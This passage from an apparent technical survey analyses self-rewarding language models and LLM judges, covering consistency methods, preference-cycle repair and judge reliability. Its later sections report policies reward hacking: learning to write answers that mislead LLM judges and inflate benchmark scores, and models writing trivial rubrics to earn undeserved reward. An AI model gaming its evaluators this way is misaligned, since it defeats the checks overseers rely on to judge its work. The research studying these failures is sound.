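| After round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| After round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

These tests have known answers, so the gain doesn't depend on another LLM's judgment. CREAM mainly helped by preventing the collapse, since its own accuracy peaked after three rounds and then slowly declined.

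### What the consistency rate measures

Wang, He and colleagues compared successive versions with two other measures. One is Spearman correlation, which is based on how far each answer's position differs between the rankings. The other, in the last column, is the share of prompts for which both versions chose the same best answer and the same worst one.

| Versions compared | Training | C | Tau | Spearman | Same best and worst |
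| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after round 1 | Ordinary | 0.39 | −0.22 | 0.36 | 3% |
| Before and after round 1 | CREAM | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 19% |
| Before and after round 2 | Ordinary | 0.46 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 12% |
| Before and after round 2 | CREAM | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 59% |

The Spearman figures probably use a scale from 0 to 1, because 0.36 on the usual scale of −1 to 1 would be hard to reconcile with a tau of −0.22. Two random rankings of five answers would have an average C of 0.5 and share both the best and the worst answer 5% of the time. With ordinary training, successive versions agreed no better than random rankings on most of these measures. Even with CREAM, the last two versions would have chosen different training pairs for 41% of prompts, because two rankings can order most pairs of answers the same way and still differ on the best or worst answer.

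Some of this agreement is automatic, because a gentler loss changes the model less, and an unchanged model would agree perfectly with its previous version. Two controls help separate this effect from the value of measuring C. In one, the researchers replaced C with the best fixed value they found, and in the other they multiplied the ordinary loss by 0.25. After two rounds, Llama 3 scored 81.3% with either control. That beat ordinary self-rewarding (80.7%), but CREAM reached 83.4%, so measuring the agreement seemed to help.

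However, C is an average over the whole dataset, so every label in a round gets the same weight. Wang, He and colleagues also tried giving each prompt its own rate, which should work better if disagreement identifies particular bad labels. This did worse, scoring 82.2% after two rounds. They attribute the result to noise, which is plausible because each rate would be based on only ten pairs. CREAM is therefore more useful for setting the weight of a whole round of labels than for finding the wrong ones.

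The paper gives 0.73 as CREAM's rate of agreement between the model versions before and after the first round, but a separate breakdown of the training data gives an initial rate of 0.39. At 0.39, the loss would favour the answer the model had ranked worst. Wang, He and colleagues consider this rate acceptable because training doesn't rely heavily on reversed labels.

The low rate may be a side effect of how the method starts. The first comparison is with the reference model, whose implicit reward relative to itself is zero for every answer, so the program ranks the answers by that model's log-probability instead. The newer version's implicit reward subtracts the same log-probability, so an answer to which the reference model gives a high probability tends to move up one ranking and down the other, even if both versions are reliable. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points in the first round, which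 is hard to explain if training favoured the reversed labels.

### Stable rankings that are wrong

A consistency rate can't reveal a mistake that both versions of the model make. Wang, He and colleagues therefore tested the rankings on pairs with known answers, some from the model's own output and some from RewardBench. CREAM was more accurate than ordinary self-rewarding on both sets, but its accuracy never exceeded 70%, which they call unsatisfying.

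Suppose that two versions agree on 92% of pairs and that each is right on 70%. Each is wrong on 30% of pairs, including half of the 8% on which they disagree, so both are wrong on 26%. The real figures for agreement and accuracy come from different sets of pairs, but they suggest that many of CREAM's stable rankings are wrong.

Llama 2, the weaker model, had an average accuracy of 49.4% before self-rewarding. Two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding reduced it to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it slightly, to 50.5%. When the labels came from an external reward model that also had access to the correct answers, Llama 2 reached 59.4%. Encouraging consistency therefore prevented the drop in accuracy but produced little of the gain that came from better labels. For Llama 3, CREAM did slightly better after two rounds than training on the external model's labels (83.4% against 82.1%), perhaps because Llama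 3's own rankings were already reasonably good.

Another experiment kept CREAM's own labels but measured their agreement with the external judge instead of with the previous version. After one round, this raised Llama 2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% and made almost no difference to Llama 3. Comparing labels with an external judge seems most useful when the model itself is a poor judge.

### Two judges inside one network

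CREAM compares the same kind of reward across two versions. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare the stated verdict and the implicit reward within one version. This is judge-reward inconsistency inside a single network. They first trained Mistral-7B with ordinary self-rewarding and counted how often the two picked different winners:

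| After round | Pairs from the previous round's training | New pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Disagreement half the time is what chance would produce. The result is most surprising for pairs the model had already trained on, because DPO fits the implicit reward to the labels for those pairs. Those labels were the previous version's stated verdicts, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mainly reflects a change in the model's stated verdicts. The judge's verdicts may now differ from its old labels because it has improved, or it may never have been reliable.

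The second explanation fits Mistral-7B better. Its stated verdicts on RewardBench were right only about 50% of the time. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other judge on half of all pairs, however accurate the other judge is.

Their method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), trains the two to agree. The model writes answers to each prompt, and a program picks two at random. The model then judges the pair with two differently worded prompts, each in both orders, and the program averages the four probabilities. The training loss has two parts:

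loss = DPO loss (only if both judges pick the same winner) + consistency loss

The consistency loss applies when at least one judge gives its preferred answer a probability above 70%. Let P be that judge's probability that answer A is better, and Q the other judge's. With P held fixed, the loss for Q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to P, a measure of how different the two are, plus the entropy of Q, a measure of how uncertain it is. Added together, these simplify to

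−Q log P − (1 − Q) log(1 − P)

This is a straight line in Q. If P is above 50%, it keeps falling until Q = 1, so a 75% verdict from one judge trains the other towards 100%, not 75%. Zhou and colleagues added the entropy term to stop the two judges from trivially agreeing at 50% on everything, but the term also means that high confidence after training is not evidence that a verdict is correct. CREAM responds to disagreement by making the model less certain, while SCIR tries to make the judges agree confidently.

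After this training, the two judges agreed on a high share of both old and new pairs, and the share rose with each round. Zhou and colleagues chart the rates but don't give the numbers. They counted only pairs on which the different judging prompts had produced the same verdict, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 50% above. Ordinary self-rewarding still had low agreement by this measure.

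### Performance after training for agreement

The next table shows Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length:

| Source of the labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated verdicts | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
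| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, SCIR raised the length-corrected win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, while ordinary self-rewarding raised it only to 24.0%. The uncorrected win rate for ordinary self-rewarding rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers nearly doubled in length, so that gain probably came from a preference for longer answers.

SCIR raised the ratings that another LLM gave the models' answers. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a small learning rate and training data unlike those tests.

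The comparison also tests more than consistency, because SCIR uses several judging prompts and a length penalty. In an ablation, Zhou and colleagues started from the round 2 model, which scored 18.5%, and repeated the last round with one component removed at a time. The full method reached 24.9%, compared with 22.7% without the consistency loss and 22.4% without the filter for agreed pairs, so each contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points gained in that round. The ablation may understate the effect of consistency training, because the starting model had already gone through two rounds of it.

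Zhou and colleagues also checked accuracy on RewardBench. When the two judges agreed, their verdicts were more accurate than either judge's verdicts overall, and SCIR's agreed verdicts were more accurate than those from ordinary self-rewarding. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of agreed verdicts rose from round to round with SCIR but fell with ordinary self-rewarding. This is the best evidence in either paper that training for consistency can make a judge more accurate.

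But agreement becomes less informative if the two judges start to share their errors. Suppose each is right 60% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs on which the judges agree | 52% | 100% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 69% | 60% |

Moving from the first column to the second would greatly increase agreement, even though the agreed labels would be worse. The RewardBench results suggest that this did not happen over three rounds, but we don't know whether it would happen over ten. The loss does not prevent it, since a confident wrong verdict moves the other judge toward it just as a right one does. Ghosh and colleagues' filter failed for a similar reason when it had no human labels.

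### Kimi K2 and tasks with known answers

A model can also get information about its mistakes from tasks that a program can check. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a large model that does this while judging its own open-ended answers.

For mathematics, coding and similar tasks, K2's reward comes mainly from checks such as running software tests. For creative writing and open questions, K2 writes several answers and then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs to produce a ranking. The critic first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. It works with three sets of written criteria, or rubrics:

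- core rubrics, which describe the values Moonshot wants the assistant to have;
- prescriptive rubrics, which are meant to prevent reward hacking;
- rubrics that human staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise K2 may weigh it against its own judgement.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps training the critic on K2's latest answers to the checkable tasks. If the critic ranks a wrong solution above a right one, the check can expose the error, even if the critic makes it consistently. Neither CREAM nor SCIR has such a check, because all their training labels come from the model itself. Training on the latest answers also helps keep the reward from going stale.

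For open-ended tasks, this depends on skill transferring from one kind of judgement to another. Checking solutions may well teach a critic to notice faulty reasoning in an essay. It is less likely to correct the critic's preference for florid prose, because a test that checks only the final answer never penalises that preference. Moonshot has to rely on the rubrics and the original preference data to correct it.

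Moonshot's newer models may work differently. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites a report on Kimi K2.5, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) cites one on Kimi K3. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), other recent methods also train the model that writes the rubrics, either together with the policy or alternating with the judge.

A model that writes its own grading criteria has another way to earn undeserved reward. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the model write a rubric before answering, and notes that the model could choose a few trivial criteria that any answer would meet. The method therefore also scores each answer against a reference rubric that the model didn't write.

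*StraTA* (2026) limits the influence of self-judgement instead. Its agent identifies the steps that went wrong in its own attempts, and these judgements contribute a small amount to a reward based mainly on whether the task succeeded. With GPT-5.5 as an independent judge, the accuracy of these judgements rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. The remaining errors should do little harm as long as the reward for success is reliable and much larger.

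## Turning circular preferences into one ranking

Kimi K2 compares its answers two at a time and then needs a single ranking of them. If these comparisons contain a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking is consistent with all of them.

### Why no reward fits a cycle

To match all three verdicts, a learned reward would need R(A) > R(B), R(B) > R(C) and R(C) > R(A). The first two inequalities imply R(A) > R(C), which contradicts the third. This holds for any function that gives each answer a single number, regardless of the network's size or how many labels it trains on. The reward can match at most two of the three verdicts.

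When a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives all three the same reward, rather than a ranking that agrees with two of the verdicts. The reward gaps A − B, B − C and C − A always add up to zero, so fitting two verdicts better makes the fit to the third worse. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, the losses are 0.31, 0.31 and 2.13, or 2.75 in total. If all three rewards are equal, each loss is 0.69 and the total is 2.08, which is the minimum. The rewards would be the same if the judge had called all three pairs ties.

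A model that reads two answers together and predicts the winner can reproduce a cycle. But the policy still needs one number per answer to maximise, so the cycle must still be turned into a single ranking later.

Even a careful judge can produce a cycle. Suppose it applies three principles to answers A, B and C. From best to worst, the first principle ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each principle is consistent, but A beats B under two of the three, B beats C under two, and C beats A under two. Condorcet described the same problem with majority votes in the eighteenth century. A judge that stresses accuracy in one comparison and clarity in the next can produce a cycle in a similar way.

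### Removing the fewest verdicts

In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure how often cycles occur and try to remove them before they affect the policy. Their conflict detection rate is the share of prompts for which the judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle, and a cycle can't include ties.

They tested several judges on RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with one good answer and three worse ones, making six pairs to compare. The judges' conflict rates averaged 4.9%, and the highest was 6.7%. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would have a rate of 62.5%, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts fit a ranking. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had relatively few conflicts. Qwen3-32B had the highest conflict rate despite good accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest conflict rate but poor accuracy. The two measures can differ partly because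 accuracy covers only the three pairs that include the good answer, so a cycle among the worse answers doesn't affect it.

Their method, deconflicted graph rewards (DGR), works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair.
2. A program removes the smallest number of verdicts that leaves no cycle. With up to ten answers, it can find the minimum by exhaustive search.
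3. Each answer's score is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely.

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. Removing any one verdict in the cycle breaks it, so there are three equally small repairs:

| Verdict removed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
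| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| C over A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| A over B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |

The verdicts give no reason to prefer one repair to another, so whichever one the program picks, the resulting order of A, B and C is arbitrary. Averaging the three repairs gives back the original scores. If the program keeps the first solution it finds, the order may depend on how it listed the answers. The choice substantially affects training. If the program removes the verdict for C over A, A's reward after step 4 rises from 0.58 to 1.07, while C's falls from 0.58 to 0.

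The method does better when cycles overlap. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D and the judge makes one mistake, preferring D to A. Every cycle includes that verdict, and no other single removal would break them all. Removing it changes the scores of A, B, C and D from 1, 1, −1, −1 to 2, 1, −1, −2, which ranks them correctly. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same six verdicts would tie A with B and C with D.

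Whether the method can correct a single mistake among four answers therefore depends on how far apart the two answers are in the correct order:

- If they are neighbours, as in three of the six pairs, the wrong verdicts still fit a ranking. There is no cycle to detect.
- If they are two places apart, as in two pairs, the result is the ambiguous cycle in the table.
- If they are the best and worst answers, the program can identify the mistake.

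Unfortunately, a judge is least likely to confuse the best answer with the worst.

### What the repair adds in training

Liu and colleagues trained two chatbots on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and compared five ways of computing the reward. The table gives their scores on Arena-Hard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers:

| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49.0 | 49.0 |
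| Judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Judge ranks the whole list at once | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Share of comparisons won | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Elo rating from the comparisons | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| DGR | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Consistent rankings are not enough by themselves to produce a better chatbot. A list ranked all at once can't contain a cycle, but chatbots trained on such lists were worse than those trained on raw comparisons with the cycles left in.

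In a separate test, Qwen3-14B scored 51.2 with the share of comparisons won and 52.7 with DGR. Removing random verdicts to break cycles gave a score of 51.6, and reversing random verdicts gave 51.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the fewest verdicts is essential.

The differences are small for such a firm conclusion. Each score is the peak over all training steps in two runs, which favours a method whose results fluctuate more. Arena-Hard reports a win rate over several hundred questions, so chance can move a score by about 2 points, though somewhat less when two chatbots answer the same questions. The DGR scores in this test are also identical to those in the main comparison in every category, even though the two were supposed to use different judging prompts. One of the comparisons may therefore mix results from two prompts.

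The repair also seems unlikely to have a large effect. In a group without cycles or ties, DGR gives the same rewards as the share of comparisons won. If about 6% of groups contained a cycle, as on RewardBench 2, the rewards in the other 94% would hardly change. Random removal should be even closer to DGR, because both remove just one verdict from a single three-way cycle. They differ only when cycles overlap. However, conflicts may have been much more common in training, where all the answers came from the same chatbot and were probably closer in quality.

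The best evidence for DGR is how often it beat scoring answers by the share of comparisons they won. It did better with all four judging prompts in a further test (by 0.6 to 1.5 points), with all three judges (by 1.3 points on average), and with every group size from four to seven answers. It did slightly worse on one writing test with Qwen3-8B. The repair probably helps a little, but these experiments can't show how much.

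Liu and colleagues also report a "dilemma", in which judging prompts that make the judge more accurate also make it less consistent. The correlation between accuracy and the conflict rate was 0.98, but across only four prompts:

| Judging prompt | Accuracy | Conflict rate | Instruction about ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% | Choose a tie whenever in doubt |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% | Prefer a tie for similar answers, but look for a clear winner |
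| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% | Prefer a clear winner |
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% | Prefer a clear winner |

The instructions about ties could produce this pattern by themselves. A tie counts as a wrong answer in the accuracy measure. It also can't be part of a cycle, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have a conflict rate of zero. A prompt that encourages ties therefore lowers both accuracy and the conflict rate, even if the judge's understanding of the answers stays the same.

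### Weighing verdicts by votes

DGR treats every verdict as equally reliable. In *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each pair several times and use the votes to decide which verdict to discard. They look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, a method voting theorists call the Kemeny rule.

Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair, and A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes. The next best ranking is C, A, B, which contradicts 10. The vote counts therefore give a reason to drop the verdict for C over A, which the winner of each pair alone did not.

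Checking every ranking takes too long for large groups, so the program fixes the order of one pair at a time, from the widest margin to the narrowest, and skips any verdict that would complete a cycle. Here it fixes A over B, then B over C, and skips C over A. Each answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers ranked below it.

The votes help only if the margins differ. If the judge gives all three circular verdicts by 8 to 0, the program still has to choose arbitrarily. The ranking also discards the margins after using them, so if there are no ties, the rewards rise in equal steps whether neighbouring answers are almost identical or very different. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same votes would put A 0.51 above both B and C and give B and C equal scores, because each won seven votes in total.

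Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared their method with a common way of using a generative reward model, which is an LLM trained to write out a judgement before naming a winner. The reward is usually the probability the model gives to an answer beating a reference answer. When the model reasons first, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, as Anthropic found with its own judge. In a related test with a model that judged one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

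They also tried a second version of their method, which compares each answer with eight "anchors", or fixed answers written in advance by a reference model. The reward is 0.1 for every anchor the answer beats. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5 judged the final results:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of winning | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
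| Wins against the other answers | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
| The same, with eight votes per pair and cycle repair | 40.0% | 10.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Anchors beaten | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 41.3% | 11.2% | 11.8 hours |

These gains are larger than those of Liu and colleagues, and the evaluation is more careful because Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose the best version of each chatbot on separate validation prompts. Extra queries to the judge don't explain the advantage. With a smaller reward model and the same number of queries, the probability-based reward reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for wins and 35.8% for anchors.

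However, most of the gain does not depend on repairing cycles. The best results came from the anchor version, which never compares the policy's answers with each other and repairs no cycles. Removing the repair from the other version lowered its AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 points with the larger one.

The anchors may work better because they preserve some information about how close two answers are. Two similar answers can both beat five of the eight anchors and earn the same reward, while the ranking always separates them. The anchors also stay the same throughout training, so an answer's reward doesn't depend on which other answers the policy wrote. But they can require more comparisons. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons per prompt, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 64.

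### How often judges contradict themselves

Conflict rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how many answers the judge compares and on what counts as a contradiction. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts both preference cycles and contradictions between ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. Its non-transitivity ratio is the share of answer sets with at least one such contradiction. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ratio was 11.7% for sets of four answers and 24.3% for sets of five.

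Most of the contradictions came from ties. The standard procedure records a tie if the verdict changes with the order of the answers. *TrustJudge* instead combines the judge's probabilities from the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, and picks the most likely of a win, a tie and a loss. This reduced the ratio for sets of five answers from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy improved much less, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama. The method mostly replaces ties with consistent choices, many of which may be no more correct than a tie.

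Contradictions between ties can also be reasonable. If A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, a judge may detect neither difference and rate both pairs as ties, but still detect that A is better than C.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE that needs no human labels. It contains 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. Feng and colleagues then compute two numbers:

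- the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the answers changes;
- the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

On the easy half of the test, the six answers come from models of very different ability. On the hard half, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resembles reinforcement learning, where the judge compares several answers from one policy. A changed verdict always requires at least one correction, so multiplying the share of changed pairs by 15 gives a lower limit for the second number. The last column of the table shows this limit:

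| Judge | Changed pairs, easy | Changed pairs, hard | Corrections needed per question, hard | Minimum due to changed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

For the LLMs, the last two columns are almost equal, so nearly all of their apparent failure to produce a coherent ranking comes from sensitivity to the order of the answers. Contradictions between stable verdicts add very little. The figures for people aren't directly comparable. Different people judged the two orders, so disagreement between people counts as a changed verdict.

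Feng and colleagues write in their summary that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but their results for GPT-5-Chat are much worse. These models are from 2025, and current ones may be more consistent.

Judges may change their criteria from one pair to the next. When each judge first wrote a set of criteria for the question and then applied it to every pair, the share of changed pairs fell by 16.1% and the number of corrections by 11.0%. Combining the verdicts of three different models also helped, usually by a few percent. Having copies of one model debate the answers mostly made the results worse.

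### Contradictions within a run and between runs

A judge whose verdicts are consistent with each other might not produce the same ranking again. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme examples. One is a judge that picks a random ranking each time and bases every comparison on it. It never produces a cycle, but its rankings are worthless. The other always gives the same circular verdicts, so it is perfectly repeatable even though no ranking fits them.

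They measure repeatability with Kendall's tau between the rankings from two runs. For consistency within a run, they count circular triples, meaning sets of three items that form a cycle. If every pair has a winner and item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of circular triples among n items is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of circular triples for n items. In the example where A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, the win counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so T = 4 − 3 = 1. The maximum for four items is 2, so the coefficient is 0.5. With four answers, the coefficient is 0 if the judge's only mistake is to prefer the worst answer to the best, and 1 if its only mistake is to reverse two answers that are adjacent in the ranking. The coefficient is more informative for long lists, because with so few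 answers a single verdict can change it from 1 to 0.

Pokharel and colleagues had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rank people by their need for housing or emergency care. The four datasets covered three groups of homeless people in St. Louis and one group of emergency department patients. Llama 3 had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets but never the most repeatable ranking. Qwen2.5 had the most repeatable ranking on all four but the lowest coefficient on three. A developer who measured only one kind of consistency could easily choose a judge that is weaker on the other.

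They also found that the share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the number of people grew. They take this as a sign that LLMs behave differently from a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced items, which predicts a steep fall. But the constant share is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from the same group. On average, a random subset has the same share of circular triples as the whole group, whatever produces the verdicts. The model predicts a steep fall only when new items extend the range of quality, not when they fill it in.

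### Do contradictions between close answers matter?

Brocai and Becker argued in September 2026 that most of these measures misrepresent a judge. The measures count every pair equally, so they mostly reflect near-ties, where judges contradict themselves most and mistakes harm the ranking least.

In tests of six fairly small judge models on two collections of school texts, the correlation between the judges' overall consistency when the two texts in a pair swapped places and the accuracy of their rankings was 0.56, which was not statistically significant. For the quarter of pairs furthest apart in quality, the correlation was 0.90. Both correlations come from only 12 combinations of judge and collection.

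True preference cycles had practically disappeared, at 0.0% of triples for every judge, because Brocai and Becker counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the pair. Almost all the remaining contradictions involved ties. Together with the SAGE figures, this suggests that many of the cycles in *Taming the Judge* would have disappeared if the judge had seen each pair in both orders instead of only once. That would double the number of queries, but the program would rarely have to invent a ranking.

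Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between a judge's order changes and its error rate on RewardBench 2, which seems to contradict Brocai and Becker. But Feng and colleagues compared 13 models ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and weaker models tend to be less consistent and less accurate. They also measured errors on individual pairs, not the accuracy of a whole ranking. Consistency may therefore help distinguish strong judges from weak ones without helping much to choose between similar ones.

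Brocai and Becker's argument is convincing for ranking a fixed collection of texts, but it applies less well to reinforcement learning. A policy's answers to one prompt are often close in quality, so few pairs may be far enough apart to correct the ranking. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation also hides how close the answers are. If a judge ranks four answers without ties or cycles, their rewards after this step are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the answers are nearly identical or very different. A random order among near-equal answers therefore produces rewards as large as those for real differences in quality.

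Random errors largely average out, but a judge that picks the longer answer in every near-tie is more dangerous. It could rank a fixed collection of answers almost perfectly, because length decides only the close pairs. But in training it would reward the longest answer in every group of nearly equal ones, so the policy would learn to write longer answers.

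## Training on one judge and testing with a stronger one

A judge's bias toward longer answers is hard to notice when the same judge evaluates the results. One remedy is to train the policy with one judge and test it with a better one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the better judge. They call it the gold-standard judge because they treat its judgments as the truth within the experiment.

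The design dates to 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human opinion and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they trained a chatbot against a smaller model, its reward from that model kept rising, but its reward from the larger one eventually fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation of a learned reward.

The newer experiment has three steps:

1. gpt-oss-120b scores about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The answers come from a range of LLMs.
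2. Smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learn to predict these scores.
3. Three chatbots with 4 to 8 billion parameters train on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Along the way, gpt-oss-120b scores their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Some of the smaller judges give a score directly, while others write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (predicted score − true score)²/81. Under this formula, a score off by 3 still earned 0.89. The reinforcement learning mostly taught them to keep to the required format.

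### Two rewards that move apart

With the judges that scored directly, most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge they trained on. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then dropped, and by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking. A larger judge led to a higher peak and a later drop, but neither a larger judge nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the drop.

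With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reduced the reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

It would have been difficult to predict this from the judges' accuracy. Liu, Yu and colleagues had measured how well each judge's scores matched those of gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

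| Judge | How it scores | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's final scores for the policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Directly | 87.8 | Poor |
| Qwen3-14B | Directly, using criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt | 89.7 | Poor |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning, but without imitating gpt-oss-120b first | 86.0 | Poor |
| Qwen3-4B | With reasoning, after imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
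| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning, after imitating gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table trained poor policies, while the one with the lowest trained a policy that scored very well. Reasoning alone was not enough, since the 8-billion-parameter judge that had never imitated gpt-oss-120b did no better than the direct judges. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Reward hacking returned when Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a judge on reasoning that averaged 43 tokens instead of 982.

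### When the strong judge is wrong too

The policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to write answers that mislead LLM judges. The researchers found this pattern consistently in the 100 or so answers they read. Before that, the results had looked like a success for reasoning judges.

The same kind of answer helped the policy score 89.6 on creative writing in Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Although the policy was a small chatbot, it scored slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4). It scored only 39.1 on the benchmark's harder prompts. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the harder prompts, also by misleading GPT-4.1.

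The learned reward and the strong judge therefore both favored bad answers. The same problem occurred with the hallucinated oracle in NetHack, where the policy exploited a flaw in the check on success. Arena-Hard was also a less independent check than it might seem, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

This may also explain why imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made such a difference. A small judge trained to imitate that reasoning may well make the same mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, so answers that exploit those mistakes get high scores from both. A judge trained only to predict the scores probably has other weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b doesn't give high scores to answers that exploit those. If this is right, the policies hacked the reward in both cases, but gpt-oss-120b could detect it only in the second. The experiments don't test this directly.

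The judge's prompt contained rules against misleading answers from the start, because Liu, Yu and colleagues had seen some in a preliminary study. They then rewrote the prompt several times to target the specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

### Why agreement on the data can vanish

The examples used to measure the judges' agreement came from the same source as their training data, but the policies' later answers did not. Training pushes a policy towards answers that the reward overrates. The test examples may include very few such answers, or none, so they can't show how much the reward overrates them.

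Fluri and colleagues proved this formally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure the harm as regret, which is how far the policy's true return falls short of the best possible return. For any particular dataset that covers every behaviour, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are datasets on which a learned reward can meet that level and still train a policy with high regret.

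Suppose a chatbot can answer a prompt in three ways:

| Answer | True value | Learned reward | Share of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| Misleading | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5% |

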